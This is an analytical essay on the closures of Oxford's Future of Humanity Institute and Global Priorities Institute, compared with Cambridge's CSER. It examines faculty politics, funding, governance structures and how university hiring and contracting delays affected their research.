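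Some of FHI's critics thought its research was not good enough. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar there, told Ough that much of it was of low quality and might even have harmed people's understanding of global risk. She objects to dividing existential risk into separate categories such as AI and pandemics, and would rather study the institutions and incentives that produce all of these risks. FHI usually replied that a small institute was unlikely to get quick results by studying the whole system. Cremer also compared Bostrom's handling of FHI's problems to a brain overriding the body's signals of stress, and described his leadership as autocratic.

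None of the public evidence shows that the faculty closed FHI because it disliked the research. Oxford praised the institute's contribution at the time, although universities tend to be polite when they close an institute.

### Which explanations fit the dates?

The freeze began more than two years before the email became public and about two years before Bankman-Fried's collapse, so neither can have caused it. Cotton-Barratt's letter also came after the freeze began, although the management problems it described were older.

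FHI had been part of the faculty for fifteen years when the freeze began. Bostrom had been stubborn and the faculty had been made up of philosophers throughout that time. Neither fact alone can explain why the faculty acted in 2020 rather than in 2010, so something else must have changed.

FHI's size is the obvious possible reason for the closure. The large grant and the new programs all date from 2018. In 2019 the staff listed ways FHI might end, and many involved administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when new rules and procedures were piling up. FHI's relationship with Oxford was therefore in serious trouble within about a year or two of the expansion, before the actual hiring freeze.

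Sandberg has compared Oxford to a coral reef with many small holes where strange fish can thrive, and FHI to a fish that outgrew its hole. Ough writes that FHI had become larger than the faculty that housed it, though he doesn't give the faculty's headcount. Oxford's reported reason for the closure was also limited capacity. Sandberg says the faculty had limited capacity to process FHI's hires, and Bostrom says Oxford told him it lacked the bandwidth to manage the institute. Oxford and FHI seem to agree that the faculty could not, or would not, do the administrative work FHI needed, though they interpret this very differently.

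FHI's growth also explains why its bad habits mattered more after 2018. While four people who ignore travel forms are a nuisance, forty who are also hiring, running scholarships and working with outside organizations can take up much of a small administrative office's time.

A shortage of administrators still doesn't fully explain the closure, because a university can hire more, and a donor willing to give £13.3 million might well have paid for some. Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford also announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, promising "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. Ough assumes the lab was meant to replace FHI. He may be right, but a new lab could need far less administration than FHI did, and the faculty would be starting afresh with different people. Either way, the faculty evidently had room for research on the future of AI, so it probably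 objected to FHI in particular.

Timpson became chair in the year of the large grant, so the timing alone can't show whether FHI's growth or the new chair did more to damage relations. The Global Priorities Institute could still hire under the same faculty, which is some evidence against a general hostility to this kind of work. But its research was more conventional, so a chair who disliked FHI might not have objected to it.

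The email may have mattered more to the final decision than to the freeze. The faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts only a few months after the investigation ended. The suspension had kept Bostrom from negotiating for FHI when it most needed a negotiator, and the scandal must have made it harder for anyone at Oxford to defend the institute. Oxford's reported denial doesn't settle the question, because it comes to us through Bostrom and because a university that had just cleared him could hardly say it was closing his institute over the same email.

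Toby Ord called FHI's closure "overdetermined" in a eulogy at the staff's wake, meaning that it had more than enough causes. That is probably true of 2023 but less true of 2020. Because FHI's contracts were short, a long enough freeze would have closed it even without a scandal. The freeze most likely came from FHI's rapid growth inside a faculty it had not stayed on good terms with, and a different director or a more patient chair might have avoided it.

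According to a former employee, the faculty formally reviewed FHI in early 2022, a year before the email came out. Ó hÉigeartaigh says he was still working with Oxford that year to find a solution. The employee never learned what the review concluded, but its findings would be better evidence of the faculty's reasons than anything FHI's staff can remember.

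## Why did the Global Priorities Institute close too?

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025, fifteen months after FHI, which was also part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Nobody involved appears to have published a reason.

GPI is the closest comparison with FHI. Both institutes belonged to the same faculty and had Open Philanthropy as their main funder. In February 2020 Open Philanthropy helped pay for a new office for both and two nonprofits, according to the grant record copied on Longterm Wiki. But GPI tried much harder to look like an ordinary academic institute, and there is no public sign that it fought with the faculty. If FHI closed only because it wouldn't behave like part of a philosophy faculty, GPI should have been able to stay open.

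### An institute designed for academics

The Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI* says its founders wanted other academics to take up the institute's questions. The founding director, Hilary Greaves, was an Oxford philosophy professor whose work the faculty already knew how to judge. GPI also worked closely with Oxford's economics department. At its launch, it held the first of its memorial lectures for the economist Tony Atkinson, and it later ran a matching philosophy series in memory of Derek Parfit.

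The Global Priorities Institute's research agendas listed open questions that a philosopher or economist anywhere could work on. One agenda covered both fields until November 2024, when the institute replaced it with separate ones for philosophy, economics and psychology. The philosophy agenda covered the ethics of the long-term future, the moral status of animals and digital minds, advanced AI, and general questions about how to set priorities.

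GPI mostly hired early-career fellows without permanent posts, who would need to impress other philosophy or economics departments when their contracts ended. FHI, by contrast, had used its short contracts to take chances on unusual people.

Academic journals are slow, so GPI first released papers in a working-paper series, sometimes years before their final publication. According to the list of posts on the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* page, GPI posted a summary of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, in September 2019. The paper's final version came out in a book in 2025.

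The institute also held 20 academic workshops and ran a summer fellowship for early-career researchers. In January 2019 it announced a pre-doctoral program in economics, which gave graduates research experience before they applied for a doctorate.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) asked questions that were less conventional than its methods. It said on its home page that it preferred projects that "the normal run of academic research" was unlikely to produce. A philosopher at GPI could spend years on whether a tiny chance of an enormous benefit is better than a guaranteed small one. That question sounds eccentric to most people, but it is a recognizable problem in decision theory.

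### Who paid for it?

GPI started with more than £4 million. Open Philanthropy gave over £2 million, and two private donors promised the rest, according to the University of Oxford's *New Global Priorities Institute opens*. The financier Luke Ding committed over £1 million, which secured several core academic posts, including those of Greaves, MacAskill and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. The investor Shamil Chandaria committed £1 million to help ensure the institute's "long-term stability".

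Open Philanthropy's money was for temporary staff. Its first grant was about £2.4 million over five years, including a supplement from 2019, according to its grant page, *Global Priorities Institute*. The grant was to pay for three non-tenured fellows, two operations staff, a larger office, visitors and seminars.

Open Philanthropy added $3.3 million in April 2020 to hire more fellows of the same kind. The next grant, in June 2021, was £2.4 million over four years, according to Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy gave another £2.0 million over two years.

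Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants were for GPI's operational costs. It gave £2.1 million in February through Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity outside the university, and another £2.4 million in October, divided between Effective Ventures and Oxford. Effective Ventures therefore probably handled some of GPI's administration.

The six grants total about $17.6 million at the exchange rates given with them, or roughly $2.35 million for each year that GPI existed. To spend that much every year indefinitely, an institute would need an endowment of nearly $60 million, assuming it drew 4 percent a year. At the same rate, Chandaria's £1 million would provide £40,000 a year, less than the cost of employing one researcher. The calculation is only illustrative, since GPI may have spent his gift rather than invested it, but it shows why even a generously funded institute can remain dependent on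 its next grant.

### What did it produce?

GPI did well by academic standards, especially in philosophy. Its staff published in *Ethics*, *The Journal of Philosophy*, *Noûs*, and *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, which are among philosophy's most selective journals. MacAskill also wrote *What We Owe the Future*, a 2022 book for general readers.

GPI's record in economics is harder to judge. Its publication list includes papers in Econometrica and the American Economic Review, but their GPI-linked authors were research affiliates who worked at other universities. The list also includes a 2020 paper by Eva Vivalt, who became GPI's director in 2023. An institute that wants to build a field can reasonably be proud of its affiliates' work, though much of it might have appeared without GPI.

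Alumni of the pre-doctoral program went on to some of the best universities for economics. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) lists fourteen placements, including two each at Chicago and the London School of Economics and others at MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. The list omits the number of participants, so we can't calculate a success rate, and GPI presumably chose applicants who already had good prospects. Still, unlike FHI's research scholars, GPI's pre-docs left with experience that economics departments recognized.

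### A critic on the staff

GPI employed both leading defenders of longtermism and one of its most persistent critics, the philosopher David Thorstad. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, published in *Philosophy and Public Affairs* in 2023, Thorstad challenged the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. He argued that a high risk can make this value much smaller than longtermists think, although one might expect the value to be greatest when the risk is high.

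The simplest version of his argument needs only a little algebra. Suppose that humanity has the same chance $r$ of going extinct in every century, and that each century it survives is worth $v$. The expected value of the future is

$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

If $r$ is 20 percent, the future is worth four centuries. If someone removes all of this century's risk but none of the risk in later centuries, humanity is certain to survive this century and then faces the same prospects as before, so the future is worth five centuries. If $r$ is only 1 percent, removing this century's risk raises the value from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, which is large but not astronomical, because humanity, if saved now, will probably die out later from something else.

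The obvious reply is that the risk may not stay the same. If humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk will fall almost to zero and stay there, surviving this century could secure a future of millions of years. Thorstad accepts that such a fall would restore the astronomical value, but he doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect one. Without refuting longtermism, his argument shows that people who think the risk is very high need a further claim about the future, which they often leave undefended.

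Gustav Alexandrie, also on GPI's staff, and Maya Eden, an affiliate, raised doubts too, arguing that in standard population models reducing extinction risk is not uniquely cost-effective. GPI's account on the EA Forum posted summaries of their paper and Thorstad's on the same day in July 2023. Mogensen published a reply to his colleague MacAskill on whether we live at an unusually influential time. Thorstad, though a critic, then edited *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) with Greaves and Jacob Barrett, and the collection included Greaves and MacAskill's main defense of longtermism.

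Academic norms probably helped. A philosophy journal will publish a good objection as readily as a good defense, and a young philosopher who finds a mistake in a famous argument becomes more employable. Thorstad's next job didn't depend on his agreeing with Greaves or on Open Philanthropy. He posted an early version of his argument on the forum in August 2022, and Open Philanthropy still gave GPI nearly £4.5 million more in 2023.

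However, FHI also had a critic among its research scholars, Carla Cremer, so an institute doesn't need GPI's habits to employ someone who disagrees with it. Thorstad disputed his colleagues' assumptions using the same tools they did, while Cremer objected to how the whole subject was divided up. Thorstad's kind of criticism is much better suited to a journal article. GPI showed that academic norms can protect arguments like his, but it's less clear that they would have done much to protect Cremer's.

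### What do we know about the closure?

On its closing page, GPI gave the date and said that a community of interested researchers would continue many threads of its work, but it didn't give a reason. Oxford, Open Philanthropy and GPI's directors don't appear to have given one elsewhere.

Other British universities have recently been more open about why they close research centers. When University College London decided to close its Institute of Advanced Studies, it said the institute "in its current form is not sustainable" (*UCL axes ‘utopian’ Institute of Advanced Studies*, Times Higher Education, 2026). UK in a Changing Europe, a Brexit research center at King's College London, is closing because it lost its funding (*King’s Brexit thinktank to close after losing funding*, Times Higher Education, 2026). We can't assume that GPI closed for the same reason just because it is a common one.

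The grant dates would fit a shortage of money. The two-year grant from August 2022 would have ended in the summer of 2024, and the four-year grant from June 2021 would have ended a month or two before GPI closed. Open Philanthropy's last known grant to the institute was in October 2023, and money had become harder to raise by late 2024. But GPI had other funders, and a grant can pay for work long after the funder announces it. GPI could also have still had a willing donor but chosen not to start another round of contracts. Without GPI's accounts or a statement from Open Philanthropy, we can't tell which explanation is right.

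GPI also had a problem with succession. Vivalt, an economist, took leave from the University of Toronto to become director in 2023 and expected to return each fall to teach. Her *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* proposed more empirical economics, a wider network of economists at other universities, more mentoring, and possible moves into psychology and AI. Vivalt resigned for personal reasons after about two years, and the philosopher Adam Bales was to take over as acting director.

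A director on leave has a permanent job to return to, which makes it easier to recruit a good one but also easier for that person to leave. Any successor from outside Oxford would have had to leave or interrupt a secure post to run an institute that depended on time-limited grants. But there is no public evidence that GPI looked for a permanent successor and failed to find one, so its director's departure may have had little to do with the closure.

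It is even less clear whether the faculty wanted GPI to close. The faculty had just closed FHI, but it had let GPI recruit while FHI's hiring was frozen, and nobody from GPI has publicly accused it of obstruction. The lack of accusations is only weak evidence of good relations, because academics who hope to keep working at Oxford have good reasons not to criticize the faculty.

Oxford still hosts an ethics center of this kind. Its 2018 announcement named the Oxford Uehiro Centre, alongside FHI and GPI, as an interdisciplinary hub that had grown out of the Faculty of Philosophy. Now called the Uehiro Oxford Institute, the center is expanding, with five new postdoctoral researchers in a year, according to its *Annual report 2025-26* (2026). Its director credits a single donor, the Uehiro Foundation on Ethics and Education, with making possible "everything we do". So an Oxford institute can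 rely on one main funder and still grow, at least while the funder stays committed.

GPI's closure makes it harder to believe that FHI could have secured its future just by completing its paperwork and publishing more in journals. Better relations with the faculty might have prevented the freeze, but they would not have given FHI permanent funding or a successor to Bostrom. GPI seems to have got on well enough with the faculty, yet it lasted only seven years, compared with FHI's nineteen.

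Fitting in did make GPI's work easier for other universities to continue. By late 2024 its own economics and psychology teams were small, and most of the work it supported in those subjects was already happening elsewhere. Former staff could take their published papers to any philosophy department. The Uehiro institute's April 2026 report describes the Parfit lecture as a continuing event, and LSE has announced its own Global Priorities Research Group, which will do philosophical research on how people and institutions should allocate their resources.

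## Does it matter which part of a university a center belongs to?

FHI and GPI, which have both closed, belonged to the same Oxford faculty, which might suggest that Oxford simply put them in the wrong place. FHI's senior staff may have thought so too, since they discussed moving to physics. CSER, which is still open, belongs to an umbrella institute at Cambridge instead of a single faculty.

A center's position affects who sits on its appointment panels, who approves its spending, whose standards its work must meet, and who argues for it when money or office space is short. In a faculty institute, which sits inside one department or faculty and answers to it, people from a single discipline hold most of these powers. An umbrella institute divides them among people from several disciplines, which ought to suit a subject that has no home discipline. CSER has recruited from many fields, but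 it has struggled to find long-term funding for a director.

### CSER's homes and directors

CSER started out in CRASSH, Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities. The philosophy faculty would have been an obvious home, since Huw Price held the university's Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy when he helped found the center in 2012.

CSER then spent about three years without a research team. CSER says its early sponsors paid for workshops, publicity and grant-writing. It also asked the European Research Council to fund a project called "A New Science of Existential Risk", which did well with the reviewers but was rejected in the final round.

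In 2016 CSER helped launch the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which studies AI and had £10 million for ten years. In November 2023 Cambridge brought the two together with a third center, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, in the new Institute for Technology and Humanity. The institute is part of the School of Arts and Humanities, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*. Cambridge groups its faculties into large schools, so CSER answers to the humanities as a whole rather than to any one discipline.

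CSER (2023) announced that Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, would become its director that July. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, funded the post for a full five years and recommended a $1 million grant to CSER in the same year. CSER could not have recruited a director without this support, according to the institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023).

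Connelly soon accepted a vice-deanship at Columbia, and by November 2024 CSER was looking for a successor for one year, full-time, part-time or on secondment from another job. According to CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), this would give the center time to make the case for a permanent post, conditional on the success of its new master's degree. It's unclear why the term was cut from five years to one. The new director was also expected to "secure longevity for the Centre within the University", though a one-year contract left little time to do so.

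S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who works on nuclear war, became CSER's director in March 2025. She was still director in June 2026, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Professor S. M. Amadae*, though the post may not be permanent. The institute's *Sonja Amadae* describes her as tenured at the University of Helsinki. If that is still right, she has a secure job in another country, as does GPI's director, Eva Vivalt.

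In January 2025 CSER listed 17 full-time staff of its own, ten of them researchers, and 29 alumni, 20 of whom had stayed on as research affiliates. It had employed postdoctoral researchers for less than ten years but already had many more former staff than current ones, as one would expect of a center that relies on short contracts.

CSER's money now comes from several sources. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British research, pays for a program to give civil servants better access to research, and CSER is taking part. The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026) advertised a job on the program this spring. Students on the master's course pay fees, and the university still asks the public for donations to the center. Across its three centers, the umbrella institute spends about £6 million a year, according to the University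 of Cambridge's *Institute Manager* (2026), and listed 53 people on its website in May 2026.

### Who chooses the staff?

Outside faculty members on FHI's appointment panels constrained some of its research hires from the start. Senior hires were even harder, and Sandberg writes that those from disciplines other than philosophy were "nearly impossible to arrange".

He doesn't explain why, but the reasons are easy to guess. A senior economist usually wants a long-term post among other economists. The philosophy faculty would have to judge research outside its expertise, and might end up responsible for a professor who can't teach its students. The economics department has little reason to give one of its posts to an institute it doesn't control. One exception was Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who joined FHI in 2017 and built what became its largest team.

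Sandberg also complains that FHI could not hire people without a conventional academic background, which sometimes kept it from hiring members of under-represented groups. This is hard to reconcile with the chances FHI took on unusual people, unless the faculty was stricter about some posts than others.

At an umbrella institute, a candidate's discipline seems to matter less. When CSER looked for Connelly's successor, it asked for a PhD in any specialist subject relevant to its aims, and it has had a historian and then a political scientist as director. Credentials still matter just as much. CSER wanted a director with an "internationally-recognised track record" in research, and even its three-year assistant professorship requires a PhD. Carrick Flynn, a Yale-trained lawyer, began at FHI by volunteering for the lowest-level office tasks, and his law degree would probably not have qualified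 him for either CSER job.

Cambridge's job adverts don't name the members of CSER's hiring panels, so we can't tell how much say the center's own researchers have. Faculties may have a say in filling the most senior permanent jobs wherever the center sits in the university. When Cambridge chose a professor of climate change policy, two central university bodies and the Faculty Board of Land Economy nominated the electors, according to the Cambridge University Reporter's *Vacancies, appointments, etc* (2017). If Cambridge created a chair of existential risk in the same way, it would have to decide which faculty should help fill it, and that could bring back the problem an umbrella institute is meant to avoid.

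### Who approves the spending?

FHI's grants went into an account within the Philosophy Faculty, whose administrators were used to running a philosophy department. Sandberg believes that the insurance research for Amlin was the department's first industry collaboration. If so, nobody in the office had handled a contract like it, and inexperience may have caused some of the delays that FHI took for obstruction.

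An umbrella institute can employ administrators who regularly handle budgets, recruitment, office space and grant applications. In June 2026 Cambridge advertised for a manager to oversee this work and lead the institute's administrative team. Three centers can share a larger team than any of them could probably afford alone, and its staff may already know how to hire a researcher from abroad because they did it for another center.

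The institute manager's job is permanent. The assistant professorship that CSER advertised for 2026 had funding for three years "in the first instance", and its research job on the public program was for a fixed term. The manager therefore has more job security than the researchers, which is fairly normal in a modern university and gives the center some continuity when researchers leave.

The manager works with the institute's academic directors but reports to the School of Arts and Humanities, and Cambridge's central research office must still sign research contracts. Like FHI, a center in an umbrella institute therefore doesn't approve its own spending. It mostly gains administrators who are more used to its requests.

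### Whose standards?

CSER published 24 pieces of research in 2022, including papers in *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, according to the Future of Life Institute. Two of the best known were about catastrophic climate change and huge volcanic eruptions. A philosophy faculty would have struggled to judge either, whereas in an umbrella institute each researcher can aim to impress their own field.

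But these are conventional successes. A paper in *Nature* has satisfied some discipline's reviewers, and it would help a researcher almost anywhere in Cambridge. An umbrella institute gives a center more disciplines' standards to choose from, but that may not help much with work that meets none of them. One of FHI's last programs tried to calculate the limits of what any future intelligence could achieve. I doubt that a committee of historians, engineers and literary scholars would have found it easier to assess than the philosophers did.

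CSER is part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which exists to study technological change, but some of CSER's subjects, such as volcanoes, are not technologies. When Cambridge launched the institute, it linked volcanoes to technology by mentioning research on how they affect "global communications systems". In September 2026, none of the six news headlines on the institute's home page mentioned CSER or existential risk, and most were about AI or other digital technology. Six headlines are not much evidence, and nobody at CSER has publicly complained of pressure to change its subject. But two of the institute's three centers study AI, so a CSER researcher who works on AI will find more colleagues and probably more opportunities than one who works on famine.

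### A board of professors

Ó hÉigeartaigh experienced the drawbacks of shared control himself as CSER's executive director. He was well below the rank of professor when he took the job, and the center already had a senior board of professors, most of whom had not worked on existential risk and saw it quite differently from him. The founder whose views were closest to his took a hands-off role, for reasons Ó hÉigeartaigh considers sound.

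By 2015 he could see that this would limit his influence over the center's direction. He talked to Bostrom about resigning, but Bostrom persuaded him to stay. He describes his job as carrying out a shared vision in which his influence was "one of many". In hindsight, he thinks that if his goal had been to pursue his own vision, he should have stayed in research until he became a professor and then started something smaller.

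This happened eight years before the Institute for Technology and Humanity existed, so he is describing CSER's own board, not the institute that now houses it. The same problem is likely wherever several disciplines share control, because each professor on the board can veto or water down a plan that looks odd from their own field, and a junior director can't easily overrule them. Bostrom, by contrast, kept FHI to his own idea of what mattered for nineteen years, and the results depended heavily on his judgment.

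The board may also have done CSER some good. A dozen influential professors who feel responsible for a center are useful allies in university politics, and Sandberg thinks FHI put too little effort into those politics. He advises any similar institute to find "friendly local translators and bridgebuilders", people who can explain it to the rest of the university. A board of insiders could do this routinely, though I expect its members would ask for some influence over the research in return.

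### Who argues for the center?

The Institute for Technology and Humanity's co-directors each lead a center as well, according to its *Directory*. Stephen Cave, a philosopher, leads CFI, and Anna Korhonen, who works on language technology, leads the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. Neither comes from CSER, so if the three centers want the same room or the same administrator's time, CSER's director has to persuade two people who each have another center to look after.

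There is no public sign that CSER has been treated unfairly, and the arrangement may simply date from a time when CSER was changing directors. The arrangement could matter more if money gets tighter. CFI's original ten-year grant dates from 2016 and should be running out about now, unless Leverhulme or someone else has extended it.

Sandberg calls the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which belonged to the same faculty as FHI, a "natural ally", and the two stayed close until FHI moved offices in 2021. GPI was another possible ally, but each had its own relationship with the faculty to protect, and Sandberg's account of the freeze doesn't mention either of them stepping in. Even in the new offices, which Open Philanthropy helped pay for, FHI's members couldn't use their own nap room because of what Sandberg calls "regulations".

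An umbrella institute can also protect its centers as a group. Cambridge's vice-chancellor publicly praised the new institute at its launch, and the university would be embarrassed to close something it had just presented as its answer to new technology. But this protects the institute more than the individual centers. A future vice-chancellor could merge CSER into a neighboring center and still truthfully say that the university was studying existential risk.

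### The Oxford Martin School

The Oxford Martin School, FHI's first funder, works across departments by paying for programs of limited length and leaving the researchers attached to their own faculties. FHI's role in the School was to look for long-term, overarching issues while the other institutes worked on more specific ones. Its breadth was therefore a reason for the School to want it, regardless of what the philosophers thought of that breadth.

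The School funded FHI through one multi-year grant and several extensions, then through the separate program that produced the research on automation. It continued the automation work under a new name, and later another, and now also houses work on AI governance.

This is a good way to start speculative research, because the School can try an idea for a few years without asking any department to commit to it for decades. It's less useful for keeping a center open. The School supplied most of FHI's money until 2016, but FHI still answered to the Faculty of Philosophy, and Sandberg's account of the hiring freeze doesn't mention the School. By 2020 Open Philanthropy had replaced the School as the main funder, so the School probably had little influence left over FHI's future and little reason to challenge a faculty over it.

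Sandberg concludes from FHI's experience that long-term money with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large sum. The School offered FHI funding for a broad range of topics, but only for short terms. I think that was a fair arrangement for a new institute but a poor one for an institute with forty staff.

### Would teaching or permanent posts protect a center better?

Cambridge seems to think teaching could secure CSER's future, since it made a permanent director's post depend on the success of a master's degree. Students bring in money every year without a grant application, and the university can see what it would lose by closing the center.

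The income from a degree would be fairly small. If twenty students each paid £20,000 and the university kept half for its own costs, to use invented numbers, the center would receive £200,000 a year. A research associate at CSER earns up to £46,049 and might cost about £60,000 with the employer's contributions, so the degree could pay for three research associates, or for a director and perhaps one colleague. The money would be a great help to a center that has had to rely on a donor for its director, though it would be only about 3 percent of the umbrella institute's annual spending.

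Fees aren't guaranteed either. If applications fell by half, the center could lose £100,000 within a year, while the lectures would take as long to prepare as before. Depending on applicants as well as donors is probably safer than depending on donors alone, since twenty applicants rarely change their minds together, but a new degree in an unfamiliar subject could go out of fashion quickly.

Offering a degree may protect a center more by obliging the university to teach its students than by bringing in income. CSER is already recruiting master's students for 2027, and a doctoral student who starts that year could need supervision until 2031. If Cambridge closed the center, it would have to find other people to teach and supervise these students. FHI's doctoral students were taking degrees in other subjects, so Oxford could close the institute without ending anyone's course.

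The freeze did so much damage to FHI because its staff were on short contracts, so permanent posts would have helped. If ten of the forty staff had held permanent jobs, Oxford would have had to dismiss them or find them other work before it could close the institute. But FHI would also have been stuck with its hiring mistakes. An institute that wanted both security and the freedom to take chances on people would need a few permanent staff and many temporary researchers.

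Cambridge hasn't clearly given CSER that core yet. Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience* describes a post designing and teaching modules for the master's course, with only three years of funding guaranteed at first. The university may well extend the post if the course maintains its enrollment.

It also matters whether permanent posts belong to the center or to a faculty. Hilary Greaves was already an Oxford professor when she founded GPI, but the institute still closed. Korhonen's chair is in Cambridge's languages faculty, so she would presumably keep it if the Institute for Technology and Humanity closed. Professors with faculty posts bring a center prestige and contacts, but the university can close the center without having to move or dismiss them. A modest lectureship tied to CSER's own degree could therefore protect the center more than a famous professor from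 another department.

A center with a loyal enough funder can do without most of this, as the Uehiro institute's growth suggests. That institute came out of the same faculty as FHI and GPI, so being close to the philosophers can't by itself explain why those two closed. It was more dangerous for an institute to grow quickly on temporary money in a faculty that didn't need it for teaching and had little experience of running anything like it.

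## How much do university hiring and contracting slow research down?

FHI's staff thought Oxford's procedures delayed their work a great deal, and they were probably right about some projects. But the few published figures suggest that a university can often sign a grant agreement within two weeks and fill an ordinary post about as quickly as other employers. Unusual requests, which existential-risk centers make often, can take far longer.

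### From an approved grant to a researcher at work

A center can start hiring once the research office has agreed the grant's terms and finance staff have opened an account. The center writes a job description, and personnel staff set the post's salary grade by comparing its duties with the university's pay scale. Once the department and the finance office have approved the post, the university advertises it, and a panel draws up a shortlist and holds interviews. The successful candidate gets an offer that depends on references and the right to work in the country. Someone from abroad may then need a visa, and most people have to work out their notice.

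Some of these steps could overlap, but universities often refuse to start recruiting "at risk", meaning before both sides have signed the final agreement. The UK government's *Independent Review of Research Bureaucracy* (2022) found that this refusal delays projects and can shorten the time left to do the research. It also found that a project can take 18 months to go from first idea to start, by which time it may be out of date. Those months include writing the application and waiting for a decision. A center with a willing philanthropist can skip much of the wait for a decision, but it still has to go through contracting and hiring.

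### How long do the steps take?

In the year to June 2026, Pennsylvania State University's median agreement with a foundation or association took 9 days from reaching the research office to the last signature, according to the university's *Office of Sponsored Programs Processing Times*. Funding documents in its liberal arts college also took a median of 9 days, but a fifth took more than 35. Agreements to use another organization's data took a median of 51 days. Penn State attributes the long delays to complex negotiations and to compliance issues such as data security.

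Many universities couldn't produce a table like this. *Managing Research Contracts 2018*, an international benchmarking study, found that fewer than 20 percent of participating universities could report contract turnaround by type, area or staff member. Universities that measure their speed may well be faster than those that don't.

Universities also tend to report shorter contract delays than companies do. In a survey of members of UIDP, a network of universities and companies, 71 percent of university respondents said it takes six months or less to agree on a research contract, while 54 percent of company respondents said it takes seven months or more (*1-Minute Survey*). They may have been thinking of different contracts or counting from different moments. Each side also tends to notice the time it spends waiting for the other, and the University of Iowa notes on its *Contract Metrics*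 page that it has almost no control over how quickly a sponsor replies. FHI and the Faculty of Philosophy could likewise have disagreed in good faith about how slow the faculty was.

Opening an account should take a few weeks. The University of Kentucky's *Sponsored Project Services Lead Times Guide* estimates that the university's offices need 8 to 18 days, though collecting the documents may add a week or two.

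Imperial College London's *Recruitment Hub* sets a target for each step its staff handle in hiring, such as 5 working days to process a request for a new post and 3 to issue a contract. The targets add up to 19 working days. Hiring takes much longer even when staff meet every target, because the targets exclude the time managers take to approve the post, the weeks the advert is open, and the panel's work.

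The University of East Anglia takes 43 days to hire someone, 8 fewer than before, according to Eploy's *University of East Anglia* (2024). Eploy sells recruitment software and presumably chose a customer with good results. The figure is close to the 44-day average that Personnel Today reported for employers in all industries in early 2023, though the comparison is rough because employers don't all start counting at the same point.

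If everything goes normally, a center with a new foundation grant might wait 9 days for the agreement, 13 for the account, 43 for the hire and 90 for the new researcher's notice period at another job. The total is 155 days, or about five months. The notice period is a guess, and the other figures come from different universities in two countries. But an independent institute would also have to wait for the notice period and most of the hiring, so the university might add only a few weeks in a normal case.

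### The 308 emails

In one unusual case, a small grant that had already been approved took 308 emails to reach FHI's account. One of FHI's administrators invented a joke unit, "the Oxford", for the work of reading and writing that many emails.

If each email took five minutes, which is a guess, the 308 emails would have taken about 26 hours, or more than three working days. Sandberg doesn't say how many weeks or months they were spread over, so we can estimate the effort but not the delay. He also doesn't say what the emails were about, and some may have been FHI's replies to questions it could have answered earlier.

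Much of the work of setting up a grant is the same whatever the grant is worth. Three days of correspondence would hardly matter for a £13.3 million grant, but could cancel out much of the benefit of one worth a few thousand pounds. This is awkward for speculative research, because a small grant is a sensible way to find out whether a strange idea leads anywhere.

### The forecasting project

During the first wave of COVID-19, FHI researchers set up the Epidemic Forecasting Project, which gave tailored analysis to officials from several governments. Sandberg says it reached 10,000 users a day. Jan Kulveit, who led the project, wanted to add medium-range global forecasts that could warn of a second wave.

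A philanthropic funder offered to pay for the expansion, but accepting the grant proved too difficult for the university, and the expansion never happened. Ough says one reason was that the money would have paid for software engineers from outside Oxford, but he doesn't explain why this was such an obstacle. A university can normally hire engineers in two ways, and neither is quick. It can employ them, which means grading and advertising the jobs, or buy their services, which means following its purchasing rules and probably negotiating over who owns the code.

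Even normal procedures would have been too slow. If the offer had come in mid-June 2020 and hiring had taken five months, as in the timetable above, the engineers would have started in mid-November, during England's second lockdown. The project needed a host that could pay freelancers within days. An independent institute could have done this, as could some of the service nonprofits that now handle money for university centers.

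Nobody can say how much difference the failure made. Governments had plenty of warnings about a second wave and often acted late anyway, so better forecasts might have changed little. But the project had already found users, and it lost its chance to expand because of how the university handled money and staff, not because of the quality of its forecasts.

### Pay scales and short contracts

FHI had to fit its new employees into Oxford's pay structure, however generous its funders were. A graded post has a minimum and a maximum salary, and the center can't offer more than the maximum to get the person it wants. This matters more for hiring software engineers and lawyers than for hiring philosophers, whose other offers mostly come from universities with similar pay scales. Ough says some of FHI's administrators could have earned "vast corporate salaries" elsewhere. A department can ask for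 a higher grade, but it then has to show that the job itself is more demanding, which takes more time.

Pay scales also help by making it harder for a director to pay a favorite more than a colleague who does the same work, and by sparing the center from negotiating pay with each new recruit.

FHI hired people on two- or three-year contracts because it was difficult to dismiss anyone at Oxford. Sandberg says these contracts also tended to select people who loved the work over "careerists".

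Short contracts are common at universities. At Cambridge, more than 69 percent of research staff are on fixed-term contracts, and 13 percent have contracts of a year or less, according to a union report described in Varsity's *Two thirds of Cambridge researchers employed on ‘precarious’ temporary contracts*. When the student newspaper Cherwell reported similar figures at Oxford, the university replied that such contracts result from the way research is funded. FHI was less typical in treating the contracts as a long trial period, after which it offered an extension to perhaps 30 percent of the people on them.

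This policy made FHI depend heavily on the hiring process it complained about. Suppose an institute has 40 staff on three-year contracts and renews 30 percent of contracts when they end. About 13 contracts end each year, so it has to hire about nine people a year to stay the same size. With two-year contracts it has to hire 14. If nine posts each stay empty for five months, the institute loses nearly four person-years of work annually, about a tenth of its capacity.

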